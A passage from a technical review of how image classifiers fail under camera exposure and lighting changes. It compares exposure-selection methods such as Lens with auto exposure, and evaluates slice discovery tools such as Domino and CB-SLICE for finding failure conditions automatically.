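| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Eight of the 11 classifiers did worse with auto exposure than with the average manual setting, even though that average includes the nearly black and nearly white photographs. EfficientNet-B0 with the best manual setting beat OpenCLIP-h with auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h is about 120 times as large. The researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results, but this inflates the figures only slightly, because several settings did almost equally well.

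Baek and colleagues conclude that auto exposure suits human viewers rather than classifiers. Another possible reason for the classifier's poor results with auto exposure is that the camera set its exposure from the entire frame, while the classifier received only the cropped picture.

### Room light can help or harm

Baek and colleagues also report accuracy for each of the 27 settings. The table below shows seven of them. Relative exposure is ISO × shutter time / f-number², divided by the same quantity for the fourth row.

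| ISO, shutter, aperture | Relative exposure | ResNet-50, lamps on / off | DINOv2-g, lamps on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 1/1,000 s, f/16 | 1/250 | 1.6% / 0.7% | 44.6% / 26.4% |
| 2,000, 1/1,000 s, f/16 | 1/31 | 33.5% / 21.8% | 84.7% / 78.9% |
| 250, 1/1,000 s, f/5 | 1/24 | 57.9% / 50.5% | 92.2% / 90.5% |
| 250, 1/4 s, f/16 | 1 | 79.3% / 80.1% | 94.0% / 94.2% |
| 2,000, 1/4 s, f/16 | 8 | 53.1% / 62.4% | 92.2% / 93.1% |
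| 16,000, 1/4 s, f/16 | 64 | 9.5% / 14.1% | 48.8% / 61.9% |
| 16,000, 1/4 s, f/5 | 655 | 0.6% / 1.6% | 1.3% / 7.0% |

Switching the lamps off lowers accuracy in the dark photographs and raises it in the overexposed ones. The likely reason is that light from the lamps raises the signal relative to the noise in a dark photograph but increases clipping in a bright one. The two effects cancel in the average over all 27 settings, where ResNet-50 scores 50.2% with the lamps on or off. With auto exposure, switching the lamps off lowers every classifier's accuracy by between 2 and 5 percentage points.

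Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of noise separately from that of darkness. The two settings give photographs of similar brightness, but f/16 admits only a tenth of the light that f/5 does, and the higher ISO makes up most of the difference while leaving more noise. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 is 24 points less accurate on the noisier photographs. DINOv2-g classifies 85% of the same photographs correctly, so most of ResNet-50's errors there do not come from lost information. At the brightest setting with the lamps on, no classifier exceeds 1.3% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing, probably because clipping has destroyed the picture.

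ImageNet-ES is a weak test of dim scenes because its camera photographs images on a television, which still shines when the lamps are off. The flat screen also casts no shadows, and no lamp shines into the lens. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a display cannot reproduce how light falls on solid objects, and they suggest using printed photographs or real objects instead.

### Printed pictures and Lens

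Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, followed that suggestion. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic banners and photographed them from 28 cm away under six combinations of brightness from the left and right lamps. They left out the combination with both lamps off because the photographs came out black. They used the same 27 manual settings and five auto exposure shots, and the resulting collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

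They used both collections to test Lens, a method that lets the classifier choose the exposure:

1. The camera photographs the scene with several settings.
2. The classifier assigns a probability to every class in each photograph. Its confidence in a photograph is the highest of these probabilities.
3. Lens keeps the photograph with the highest confidence and uses the classifier's answer for it.

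Lens needs neither labels nor retraining. The average accuracies for 12 classifiers, which scored 90.7% on the original pictures, were:

| Choice of exposure | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| One fixed setting, chosen with hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Best setting for each picture, chosen with hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

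Lens led auto exposure by about 26 points on both collections. Its 12-point lead over the fixed setting on ImageNet-ES is less impressive, because the researchers chose one fixed setting to suit both collections. In the earlier tests of individual settings, which allow a fairer comparison, the 11 classifiers averaged about 87.5% on ImageNet-ES at ISO 250, 1/4 of a second and f/16. The same 11 averaged 85.7% with Lens. A well-chosen fixed exposure can therefore do at least as well as Lens where the light hardly changes.

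Taking 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, which is too slow for many moving scenes. Using only the 18 quickest settings cuts this to 0.16 seconds. With those settings, EfficientNet-B0 lost no accuracy on ImageNet-ES, but its accuracy on the printed pictures fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, because short exposures collect little light from a target that doesn't emit its own. With only the nine quickest settings, all with exposures of 1/1,000 of a second, another classifier, ResNet-18, got 2.9% of the printed pictures right.

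Lens also fails when a classifier is confident but wrong, which Baek and colleagues name as its main weakness. This overconfidence helps explain the gap between the accuracy with Lens and the accuracy with the best setting for each picture, chosen in hindsight. The hindsight figure is too high to be a fair target, though, because it counts a picture as correct if the classifier gets any one of 27 photographs right. Some of those successes are luck, which may be why the figure for ImageNet-ES is higher than the accuracy on the original pictures.

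### Several exposures for a vision-language model

Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, adapted the idea to vision-language models. Their method combines several photographs instead of using only the one that gives the most confident prediction. It compares the model's internal response to each photograph with its typical response to ImageNet pictures, and keeps the five closest matches. It then makes 64 versions of each by cropping and flipping, selects the roughly 3% of versions on which the model is most certain, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions for them.

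With MaPLe, a version of CLIP with extra trained inputs, accuracy on the printed pictures was 39.5% with auto exposure, 64.7% with Lens and 67.3% with the new method. A vote that drew on all 27 exposures reached 66.4%, so most of the improvement came from having other exposures available rather than from the method for choosing among them.

Their tests also show the limits of correcting a picture after taking it. They tried seven methods that adjust a model's prompts or predictions during use. On ImageNet-ES with auto exposure, the best of these reached 58.2% accuracy, while the multi-exposure method reached 87.9%. Randomly changing the brightness and colour of the photographs lowered the accuracy of all seven. These results are consistent with some of the auto exposure photographs having lost information, but don't prove it.

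The method works only if the scene stays still for several photographs. The evidence for it comes from the same two collections of photographs as the evidence for Lens, so an unusual feature of those photographs could affect both.

### A second team repeats the photographs

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested whether Lens keeps its advantage in a different set-up. They randomly chose 20 of the 1,000 source pictures in ImageNet-ES Diverse, printed them on vinyl and photographed them in their own dark room. They used the same 27 manual settings, took three auto-exposure shots and set a studio light to five levels from 1% to 100%.

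They combined two print sizes with two degrees of zoom. In the small prints, each pixel of the source became one printed dot at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide measured about 2 cm. The large prints were 13 cm wide. The camera stood 21 cm from the page and photographed each print first with a wide view (28 mm focal length) and then zoomed in. For comparison, the team took the photographs of the same 20 pictures from the released benchmark. The average accuracies of 12 classifiers were:

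| Set-up | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best setting per picture | Random setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% | 31.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% | 37.4% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% | 56.4% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% | 58.9% |
| Released benchmark | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% | 19.8% |

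Lens led auto exposure by 21 points in the released benchmark but trailed it by 0.6 to 1.6 points in all four new set-ups. Each of the 20 pictures accounts for 5 points, so the small deficits could easily disappear with a different sample. The loss of the 21-point lead is much harder to attribute to the choice of pictures, because the lead still appears in the benchmark's own photographs of the same 20.

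The classifiers also differed in ways the averages don't show. With the large prints, Lens raised the accuracy of the three ResNets and EfficientNet-B0 by 2 to 9 points but lowered that of the three SwinV2 models by 3 to 7 points, so anyone considering Lens would have to test it with their own classifier.

Print size had the largest effect. In the wide view with auto exposure, accuracy was 32 points higher for large prints than for small ones. The gap was about the same with the best fixed setting, so a better exposure could not make up for the small prints. Zooming in raised accuracy by 7 points for small prints and 1 point for large ones.

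### Why was auto exposure so poor in the original benchmark?

The released photographs most resemble the small prints in the wide view. A typical picture takes up about 280 by 210 pixels in the released photographs and 310 by 235 in the wide view. Accuracy on the two sets differs by only 3 or 4 points with Lens or the best fixed setting, but by 25 with auto exposure. If blurry printing were the main reason for the low auto-exposure score in the benchmark, it should have lowered the other scores by a similar amount. The comparison therefore suggests that the main reason was the exposures the original camera chose.

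Yuan and colleagues offer four possible explanations: poorer printing or photography, the area of the frame that the camera used to set the exposure, differences in lighting, and differences between the cameras. They did not test these separately, but they noticed that the benchmark's auto-exposure photographs often look dark as well as blurry.

The pictures may be dark because of the area the camera used to set exposure. Judging by the size of the released crops, a typical picture fills only about 0.2% of the original frame. If a white page fills most of the rest, auto exposure will darken the picture just as it darkens a snowy field. But this can't be the whole explanation. The small prints in the new frames also sat on a white page and filled only about 0.3% of the frame, yet auto exposure did almost as well on them as the best fixed setting. The two cameras may weigh the parts of the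 frame differently, or the surroundings may have differed in brightness. The uncropped originals and their exposure records could help settle this.

In the re-examination, the best setting for each picture still beat auto exposure by 8 to 25 points in the new set-ups, so exposure control may be useful. Part of that gain is again luck, but a better method of choosing exposures might achieve the rest.

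### Four real objects

In a pilot study without prints, Yuan and colleagues also photographed scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog under reflected light, front light and backlight, using 288 manual settings. Average accuracy was 62.5% with auto exposure and 51.4% with Lens. Choosing the best setting for each scene gave 97.9%, but a success by chance is even more likely with 288 attempts than with 27.

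Auto exposure beat Lens with eight of the 12 classifiers, lost with two and tied with two, but all 12 were tested on the same four objects. Four objects under three lights make 12 scenes, so the 11-point difference is little more than one scene per classifier. The pilot gives some reason to doubt that Lens generally improves on auto exposure, but it can't show which is better for real objects. Lighting the objects from behind is the closest these experiments come to putting the sun behind an object, and none tests the sun shining into the camera's lens.

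### How much of a drop is due to dim light?

Suppose a tester compares ResNet-50's accuracy on the original ImageNet files with its accuracy on auto exposure photographs in the unlit room. Accuracy falls from 86.3% to 30.0%, and the tester might blame darkness for the loss of 56 points. The results for individual settings in ImageNet-ES divide it up differently:

| Image | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
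| Original file | 86.3% | |
| Photograph of the screen, lamps on, ISO 250, 1/4 s, f/16 | 79.3% | −7.0 |
| Same settings, lamps off | 80.1% | +0.8 |
| Auto exposure, lamps off | 30.0% | −50.1 |

Photographing the screen lowers accuracy by 7 points, switching off the lamps doesn't lower it, and auto exposure accounts for the rest of the drop. If auto exposure comes before the change in light, switching off the lamps lowers accuracy by 4.4 points, but that is still only a small part of the total.

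In Im and colleagues' tests with printed pictures, plain CLIP scored 87.6% on the originals and between 34.9% and 39.4% on the prints under six lighting combinations with auto exposure. Differences in lighting between the combinations therefore account for at most 4.5 points, while at least 48 points of the drop are common to all six. Brighter lamps or better exposures might recover some of that loss, but comparing these combinations can't show how much.

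The baseline for a test of dim light should be a photograph of the same target in good light, with the same print, framing and camera. Testers should also photograph each target in dim light with both auto exposure and a manual exposure chosen using other pictures. If the manual exposure restores accuracy, the classifier works in the dim scene and the auto exposure is the problem. If accuracy stays low at every exposure, the cause may be too little light, a poor target or a weakness in the classifier.

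Even a matched baseline does not remove every effect of the set-up. A small or blurry print may show so little detail that a slight loss of light causes an error that would not occur with a sharp print. Repeating the test with a second print size or framing would show whether the drop in accuracy depends on the target.

### What should the test report include?

Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers describe how they captured their images and repeat the comparison in more than one set-up. They had to reconstruct parts of the original procedure from the published description and the released files, because the full details were not available. For another team to repeat a test and interpret its results, the report should give:

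- the size, resolution and material of each print, or the size and brightness of the screen
- the distance, focal length and share of the frame that the target fills
- the position and colour of the lights, and the light level at the target in lux
- the camera, lens, focus method, file format and exposure-metering mode
- the ISO, shutter speed and aperture of every photograph, including those the camera chose itself
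- the method of cropping and resizing, with the uncropped files where possible
- the number of different source pictures or objects as well as the number of photographs
- the accuracy for each combination of light and exposure, and which images the team used to choose the "best" setting

The light level in lux matters because a lamp's setting alone doesn't determine how much light reaches the target. A studio light at 20% may be brighter than a ceiling lamp at full power, and moving either one changes the light level. Repeated photographs of one picture, like frames from one video, are not independent. Yuan and colleagues took 12,000 photographs of prints across their four set-ups, but these show only 20 different pictures.

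## How are failure conditions found when nobody has listed them?

Tests in a dark room cover only the lights and camera settings that the testers chose. Error breakdowns, edited images and generated images have the same limit, because each starts from a list of conditions. If a classifier fails on signs seen through wet glass and nobody thought of wet glass, none of these methods will reveal the failure.

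Slice discovery is an automatic search for coherent groups of images on which a classifier errs unusually often. For tables of records, programs such as FreaAI can search the columns. Photographs have no columns, so programs usually represent each image as an embedding, look for groups of similar embeddings with many errors, and then describe what the images in each group share. The description, such as "street at dusk", is a candidate failure condition that still needs checking.

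### Grouping images by content and by error

An ordinary clustering program would group the test images by appearance alone and might return buses, trees and stop signs. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, added the classifier's errors to the clustering. Their method, which later studies often use for comparison, assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has a typical embedding with some spread around it, its own mix of true classes and its own mix of classifier answers. Domino looks for the groups that make the data most probable, by maximising:

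Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log [ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> P(*j*) × P(*z<sub>i</sub>* | *j*) × P(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *j*)<sup>γ</sup> × P(*ŷ<sub>i</sub>* | *j*)<sup>γ</sup> ]

Here P(*j*) is the share of images in group *j*, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of image *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its true class and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier's answer. γ sets the weight of the classes and answers relative to the embedding. The program alternates between estimating how strongly each image belongs to each group and recalculating the groups from those estimates.

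Suppose the classifier labels a stop sign at dusk as "speed limit". Group A contains stop signs of all kinds, and the classifier labels 2% of them "speed limit". Group B contains stop signs at dusk, and it labels 60% of them "speed limit". The groups are equally large, and the image's embedding is four times as probable in A. With γ = 0, the wrong label is ignored, so the image is four times as likely to belong to A. With γ = 1, the wrong label counts fully. It is 30 times as common in B, so the image is 30/4 = 7.5 times as likely to belong to B. If γ is too high, the images in a group share a type of error but little else.

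To describe a group of images, Domino averages their embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. Without this subtraction, it would probably describe a group of mostly stop signs as just "stop sign". Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the phrase with the largest dot product. The comparison requires an encoder, such as CLIP's, that gives images and text comparable embeddings.

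With real trained classifiers on natural images, embeddings from a separate encoder, either CLIP or BiT, gave scores nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's own final layer. CLIP worked no better than BiT, which was trained only on images. The advantage over the final layer was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading clue, probably because its final layer then represented that clue. A separate encoder therefore seems safer for conditions the classifier does not use as clues, such as lighting. But the camera traces that Ramos and colleagues found in many encoders could also lead a program to group images by phone model.

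An earlier method by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, looks for one bad region at a time. It places a centre μ among the embeddings and gives image *i* the weight:

*k<sub>i</sub>* = max(1 − τ‖*x<sub>i</sub>* − μ‖², 0)

Images near the centre have a weight close to 1, and those far away have a weight of 0. The program adjusts the region's centre (μ) and width (through τ) to maximise the weighted average loss, which measures how badly the classifier's probabilities miss the correct answer. The total weight must stay above a chosen minimum, or the region would shrink to a single image with a very high loss. After finding a region, the program reduces the losses there and searches again.

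For a network that guessed the perceived gender of faces, the first five regions contained side views, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor lighting, and Asian faces. The individual images with the highest losses had various problems, including blur and poor lighting, but no clear pattern. On ImageNet, the five regions mostly contained related subjects, such as tools, dogs and green plants. A tester who searches for errors hoping to find a lighting condition may instead find objects that are hard to tell apart.

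The minimum size also limits which conditions this search can isolate. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum at 2% of the data because they found that much smaller regions showed no clear theme. In the invented set of 10,000 road scenes, a region would therefore need a total weight of at least 200. Only 100 images combine direct sunlight with a wet road, so even if each had a weight of 1, other scenes would make up at least half of the region's weight.

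### Comparing hard images with easy ones nearby

Other methods, such as LADDER, compare failures with successes more directly. LADDER takes the difference between the mean embeddings of the correctly and wrongly classified images. It retrieves sentences that match this difference, and a language model proposes attributes based on them. If sentences about daylight match the correctly classified images, for example, a lack of daylight might be causing the errors.

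A single average can hide opposite problems. Suppose half of the failure cases are too dark and half are too bright. Their mean embedding might resemble that of a normally exposed picture, and brightness would disappear from the comparison. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, avoid this by comparing smaller groups:

1. They split the images into hard and easy ones according to the model's confidence, or its actual performance if the correct labels are available.
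2. They cluster the hard images and the easy images separately.
3. They pair each hard cluster with the easy cluster closest to it.
4. They select sentences that fit the hard cluster but fit its easy neighbour less well.

In one test, comparing all the hard images with all the easy ones gave very poor results. Splitting the images by the model's confidence needs no labels, but it puts confident errors among the easy images, which is a serious weakness with an overconfident model such as Qwen2-VL.

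Csurka and colleagues tested four ways of choosing sentences, one of which skipped the comparison with the easy cluster. The main tests on weather and light used a segmentation network trained on clear daytime streets. A sentence counted as a real weakness if performance on the matching images was at least a fifth of a standard deviation below the average for the whole collection. The table shows whether each sentence met this threshold in each of three collections of road scenes, followed by the number of methods that returned it.

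| Sentence | WD2 | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "taken at night" | weak, 4 | weak, 3 | weak, 1 |
| "taken in a foggy weather" | weak, 1 | weak, 0 | not weak, 4 |
| "taken in a rainy weather" | weak, 3 | weak, 0 | not weak, 3 |
| "with reflection on the road" | weak, 4 | weak, 1 | weak, 1 |
| "with underexposure" | not weak, 2 | not weak, 0 | weak, 1 |

On ACDC, the comparison with easy images removed "taken at night" because the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes. All four methods returned fog, which appeared in the hard clusters, but the network's performance in fog wasn't far enough below average to count as a failure condition. The network may still perform poorly in fog, because the average covers all of ACDC, which contains many difficult scenes.

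When the researchers split the ACDC images by actual performance instead of confidence, the comparisons recovered the sentences about night, evening and dusk but missed some that the confidence split had found, including motion blur and underexposure. A tester with labelled images could run both versions, since each found weaknesses the other missed.

The same approach works on classifiers. For networks trained on NICO++, a collection of images showing objects in different surroundings, it found combinations that had been rare in training, such as "landways" in dim lighting. On ImageNet, the sentences for one group of misclassified acoustic guitar images described a person holding the guitar on a stage, and the sentences from two of the methods also mentioned blur.

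These methods can only return sentences that are on their lists, but a longer list is not always better. One list, written by a language model, contained several versions of the same idea, including "mesmerizing moonlight" and "miraculous midnight". The methods kept only three sentences per cluster, so they could not return all the matching versions and scored lower on coverage. A shorter list written with the camera and its use in mind would be easier to interpret.

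### Tags, written hypotheses and concepts

HiBug2 starts from descriptions instead of clusters. It uses a vision-language model to tag the images, then looks for combinations of tags associated with errors. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran HiBug2 on object detectors and got 3,666 slices, 2,770 of which combined three tags. Testing that many slices requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

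Tags also lose relationships between objects. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" do not record whether the person hides the bicycle or the bicycle hides the person. Zhang and colleagues therefore use full sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model writes some of them from a description of the task and others from captions of sampled images. A vision-language model then judges how well each sentence fits each object, using the scores it gives to the answers "yes" and "no":

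match = *e*<sup>yes</sup> / (*e*<sup>yes</sup> + *e*<sup>no</sup>)

If the score for "yes" is 2 units higher than the score for "no", the match is 88%. The program keeps a sentence if errors become more common as the match gets stronger. It rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent, and could not test cars hidden by trees because there were too few. The main version of the test uses the steepest trend found in any of many overlapping subsets. Some subsets may contain as few as five objects, so chance could easily produce a steep trend. Another version uses rank correlation and performed about equally well, even with a correction for multiple comparisons.

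On a benchmark of detection errors, sentences written from the task description alone had a Precision@10 of 0.62 (on a scale from 0 to 1), those based on captions scored 0.21, and both together scored 0.73. Much of the success therefore came from a language model's general knowledge of what makes objects hard to detect. HiBug2, which searches tag combinations, scored 0.63, so asking a language model to list likely difficulties worked about as well.

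These methods describe the images without examining how the classifier reaches its answer. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a concept bottleneck model, a network that first estimates the probability of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those probabilities alone. A person can change one concept and see how the prediction changes. For a concept with estimated probability *c*, CB-SLICE measures its influence on a wrongly classified image as:

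*T* = (1 − *c*) × *D*<sub>0</sub> + *c* × *D*<sub>1</sub>

*D*<sub>0</sub> is the size of the change in the class probabilities when the concept is set to absent, and *D*<sub>1</sub> is the size when it is set to present. The program selects the most influential concepts for each class and clusters the wrongly classified images by the network's estimates of those concepts. It then changes the concepts again to find which ones most affect an image's place in a cluster, and uses those concepts to describe the cluster.

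In one cluster, the network had mistaken landbirds for waterbirds. CB-SLICE attributed the errors mainly to the network misjudging the birds as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so that mistake pushed the prediction towards "waterbird", especially when there was a lake in the background. A water background alone does not explain the errors, because the network classified about 80% of the pictures of landbirds on water correctly.

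In other clusters, the network recognised every listed concept and still predicted the wrong class. One such cluster was men with blond hair and without a big nose. Only about 1.5% of the images of men had this combination, compared with about 22% of the images of women, which suggests the network was trained on too few examples of such men.

CB-SLICE needs images with concept labels, so it cannot discover glare unless the labels include glare or something closely related. It also explains a concept bottleneck model, so a team with an ordinary classifier would have to train a second network, whose errors may differ from those of the classifier in use. Konforti and colleagues note that such a model can be built on top of an existing network, which would make the two more similar.

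### How often do the methods find planted weaknesses?

Researchers usually test a slice discovery method by planting a weakness in a classifier and checking whether the method finds it. They might train the classifier on very few night photographs, or make one background a misleading clue to the class. One score, precision@10, is the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the group with the planted weakness. If the method returns several slices, researchers usually score the one that best matches that group.

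Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 such tests from ordinary photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The planted groups were rare in training, contained a misleading clue or had many wrong labels. A test counted only if the model's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted group. Domino identified 36% of the groups, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. For the photographs, Domino's first description of a group was its exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. The name or a synonym was among the first ten descriptions in 49% to 57% of cases.

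Konforti and colleagues compared methods on four collections of images with known weaknesses. In Waterbirds, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, and the weak groups are the exceptions. Similarly, most cats in MetaShift are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The task in CelebA was to classify the sex of people in photographs, and the task in MNIST-Sum was to add two handwritten digits. The first number in each cell is Precision@10, and the second is the share of the whole slice that belongs to the planted group. All the results are for concept bottleneck models trained in a single stage.

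| Collection | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

Ten typical images can be misleading about the rest of a slice. On MetaShift, most of Domino's ten typical images belonged to the planted groups, but 60% of all the images in its slices did not. A tester who calculated an error rate from such a slice would be measuring a mixture of conditions.

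Liu and colleagues tested whether text that accompanies an image helps. They adapted Domino to chest X-rays by joining the embedding of the image to embeddings of the doctor's report and of the recorded metadata, such as the view. They planted a misleading clue (tubes and other devices), a rare view and wrong labels, and repeated each test 100 times. These are some of the average Precision@10 scores:

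| Information used | Misleading clue | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All errors, without grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata worked best for the rare view because it recorded the view. Breaking down errors by view would have found the same weakness, so it makes sense to check the recorded conditions before searching for hidden ones. With wrong labels, metadata alone performed badly, and more than half of the runs produced no valid slice.

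The scores overstate how useful the grouping was, because the researchers reported the best of up to five slices, and a user without the answer key could not tell which slice was best. Drawing ten errors at random five times and keeping the best draw would give expected scores of about 0.65 for the misleading clue, 0.47 for the rare view and 0.83 for the wrong labels. Only the rare-view results are clearly better than this. The comparison is rough, because the slices could also contain correctly classified images and some runs may have returned fewer than five slices.

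### Why are planted weaknesses easier to find than real ones?

A planted weakness often accounts for most of a classifier's errors. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for this. Suppose a share ρ of the images follow a misleading pattern, such as waterbirds on water, and the classifier follows the pattern in all but a small share ε of cases. It then errs on ε of the ordinary images and 1 − ε of the exceptions. By Bayes' rule, the exceptions' share of the errors is:

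(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 95% and ε = 2%, the exceptions are 5% of the images but 72% of the errors. Someone who sorted the errors by true class and picked ten at random would get a Precision@10 of about 0.72. This may explain why, in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, a table of true classes against predicted classes beat Domino's mixture model on weaknesses caused by misleading clues.

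Real conditions rarely dominate the errors to this extent. In the invented road scenes, dark images account for only 75 of the 450 errors, so ten random errors would include fewer than two dark images on average. Each of the other conditions also causes errors, and some errors have no describable cause.

CB-SLICE also has an advantage because it clusters only misclassified images, where the planted groups are already more common. Konforti and colleagues think this probably helped it outperform the other methods. Running every method on the same misclassified images would be fairer, though some need correctly classified images for contrast.

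The same method can score very differently on the same collection. Domino's Precision@10 on Waterbirds was 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' tests but 0.53 in Konforti and colleagues' test of an ordinary network. One likely reason is that the tests searched different sets of images. In the official validation set, background and type of bird are not linked as they are in training, so birds on unusual backgrounds are less rare. Konforti and colleagues replaced that set with images drawn from the training set, where the link remains. Difficult conditions are usually rare in real test sets too, so those sets are more like the one Konforti and colleagues used.

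NICO++ is a harder test than Waterbirds. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the misleading link between objects and surroundings from 75% to 95%. Across that range, Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27, LADDER rose from 0.32 to 0.54, and their own method, GH-ESD, scored between 0.64 and 0.69. So a score near 1 on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a method will find a subtler weakness.

Even benchmarks based on natural errors can remove part of the difficulty. For their detection benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected real errors from four detectors, and three researchers sorted them into 21 kinds. Annotators spent 1,500 hours on this benchmark and a similar one for segmentation. If an object belonged to none of the 21 kinds, the team replaced the detector's prediction with the correct answer. This allows precise scoring, but a real search would also have to deal with errors outside those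 kinds.

Planted tests can also be too strict. A classifier may have weaknesses that the researchers didn't plant, and a method gets no credit for finding them. CB-SLICE found that its digit-adding network often read a 3 on the right as a 2, an error nobody had planted. To reduce this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues also used simulated classifiers whose other errors were random. But random errors create no competing patterns, so these tests are again simpler than real cases.

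A search that finds no failure conditions is weak evidence that the classifier has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their method could give users a false sense of security, and recommend using it alongside tests on representative, accurately labelled data. If none of the test images was taken through wet glass, no method that analyses those images can show how the classifier performs on images that were.

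### Descriptions that fit the images but not the errors

A description can fit a cluster of failure cases without identifying a weakness, as "fog" does when the robust cases are just as foggy. Csurka and colleagues therefore score coverage, the share of a cluster's images that a sentence fits, separately from whether performance is lower on images that match it. The method that ignored the easy clusters had the best coverage, but on some collections most of its sentences did not identify a weakness.

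A word may also stand in for another condition. When Liu and colleagues planted wrong labels in frontal chest X-rays, "portable" was consistently among the most distinctive words in the accompanying text, because portable machines usually take frontal views. A tester who took the word literally might blame the machine. In road scenes, "headlights" could stand in for darkness, rain or a particular camera that worked only at night.

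Some fluent descriptions are wrong, so even a plausible one needs checking. Konforti and colleagues give an example in which a network misclassified photographs of women. Domino produced the explanation "man", and another method, Bias-to-Text, produced "native". Neither explains why the network failed. The example does not show how often such mistakes occur, because the researchers chose it to show the advantage of their own method, CB-SLICE, and Domino had to describe a cluster that CB-SLICE had formed.

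Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, to judge whether the discovered slices matched the known ones. It rated 74% of GH-ESD's slices as relevant, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. But the same model had written the sentences describing GH-ESD's slices, so it may have favoured its own wording. The Precision@10 scores don't have this weakness, because they rely on people's labels.

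### Experts inspect a traffic-light detector

Visual tools leave more of the interpretation to people. In *VATLD*, Gou, Zou and colleagues (2020) built one for a detector that finds traffic lights in road scenes. They cropped 10,683 traffic lights from the training images and trained a network to represent each as 32 numbers, from which it could redraw the picture. Changing one of the numbers changed a visible property of the redrawn picture, such as colour or darkness. The tool arranged the traffic lights on a map by similarity and coloured the map by the detector's confidence. When an expert selected a region where the detector was weak, the tool ranked the 32 numbers by how well they distinguished the traffic lights in that region from the rest.

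The tool also searched for small changes to the 32 numbers that would make the detector miss a light it had found. It succeeded for 6,830 of 7,286 lights, or 94%. The smaller the change needed, the less robust the detector was for that light. The experts found a region of low robustness among dark lights with unclear colours. The original scenes showed that these lights appeared dark because they were far away, in the shadow of a building or tree, or partly hidden. Labelling this weakness "night" would therefore have been wrong, and collecting ordinary night scenes might have missed its causes.

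The map also showed low confidence on very bright red lights. These were more common in the test images than in the training images, which suggests the detector had been trained on too few of them. The experts found that some confident detections without a matching label were real traffic lights that the annotators had missed. Less confident false detections included pedestrian signals and the rear lights of cars. An automatic method that relies on the labels could easily report missing labels as a weakness of the detector.

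Gou and colleagues worked with four experts for over a year. The experts praised the tool for helping them find weak spots but found some of its displays overwhelming. Two of them had contributed to the research, and the study had no comparison group working without the tool. Eyuboglu and colleagues left controlled user studies of their descriptions for future work. High Precision@10 shows that a slice contains the right images, but a user still has to recognise what they share and decide what to test next.

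### Confirming a proposed condition on new images

Suppose a search returns 40 images with 30 errors and describes them as "street at dusk". The 75% error rate is weak evidence of how often the classifier fails at dusk in general, because the program used the classifier's wrong answers to form the group. The group would contain many errors even if dusk had only a small effect. Grouping new images the same way has the same problem if it again uses the true classes and the classifier's answers.

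The tester should turn the description into a rule that people can apply without seeing the classifier's answers, such as "the sun is below the horizon but the sky is still light". If 400 new images meet the rule and the classifier gets 24 wrong, the error rate at dusk is 6%, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 8.8%. That is above the 3% baseline in clear daylight, so the weakness is probably real, but it is far smaller than it appeared in the original group.

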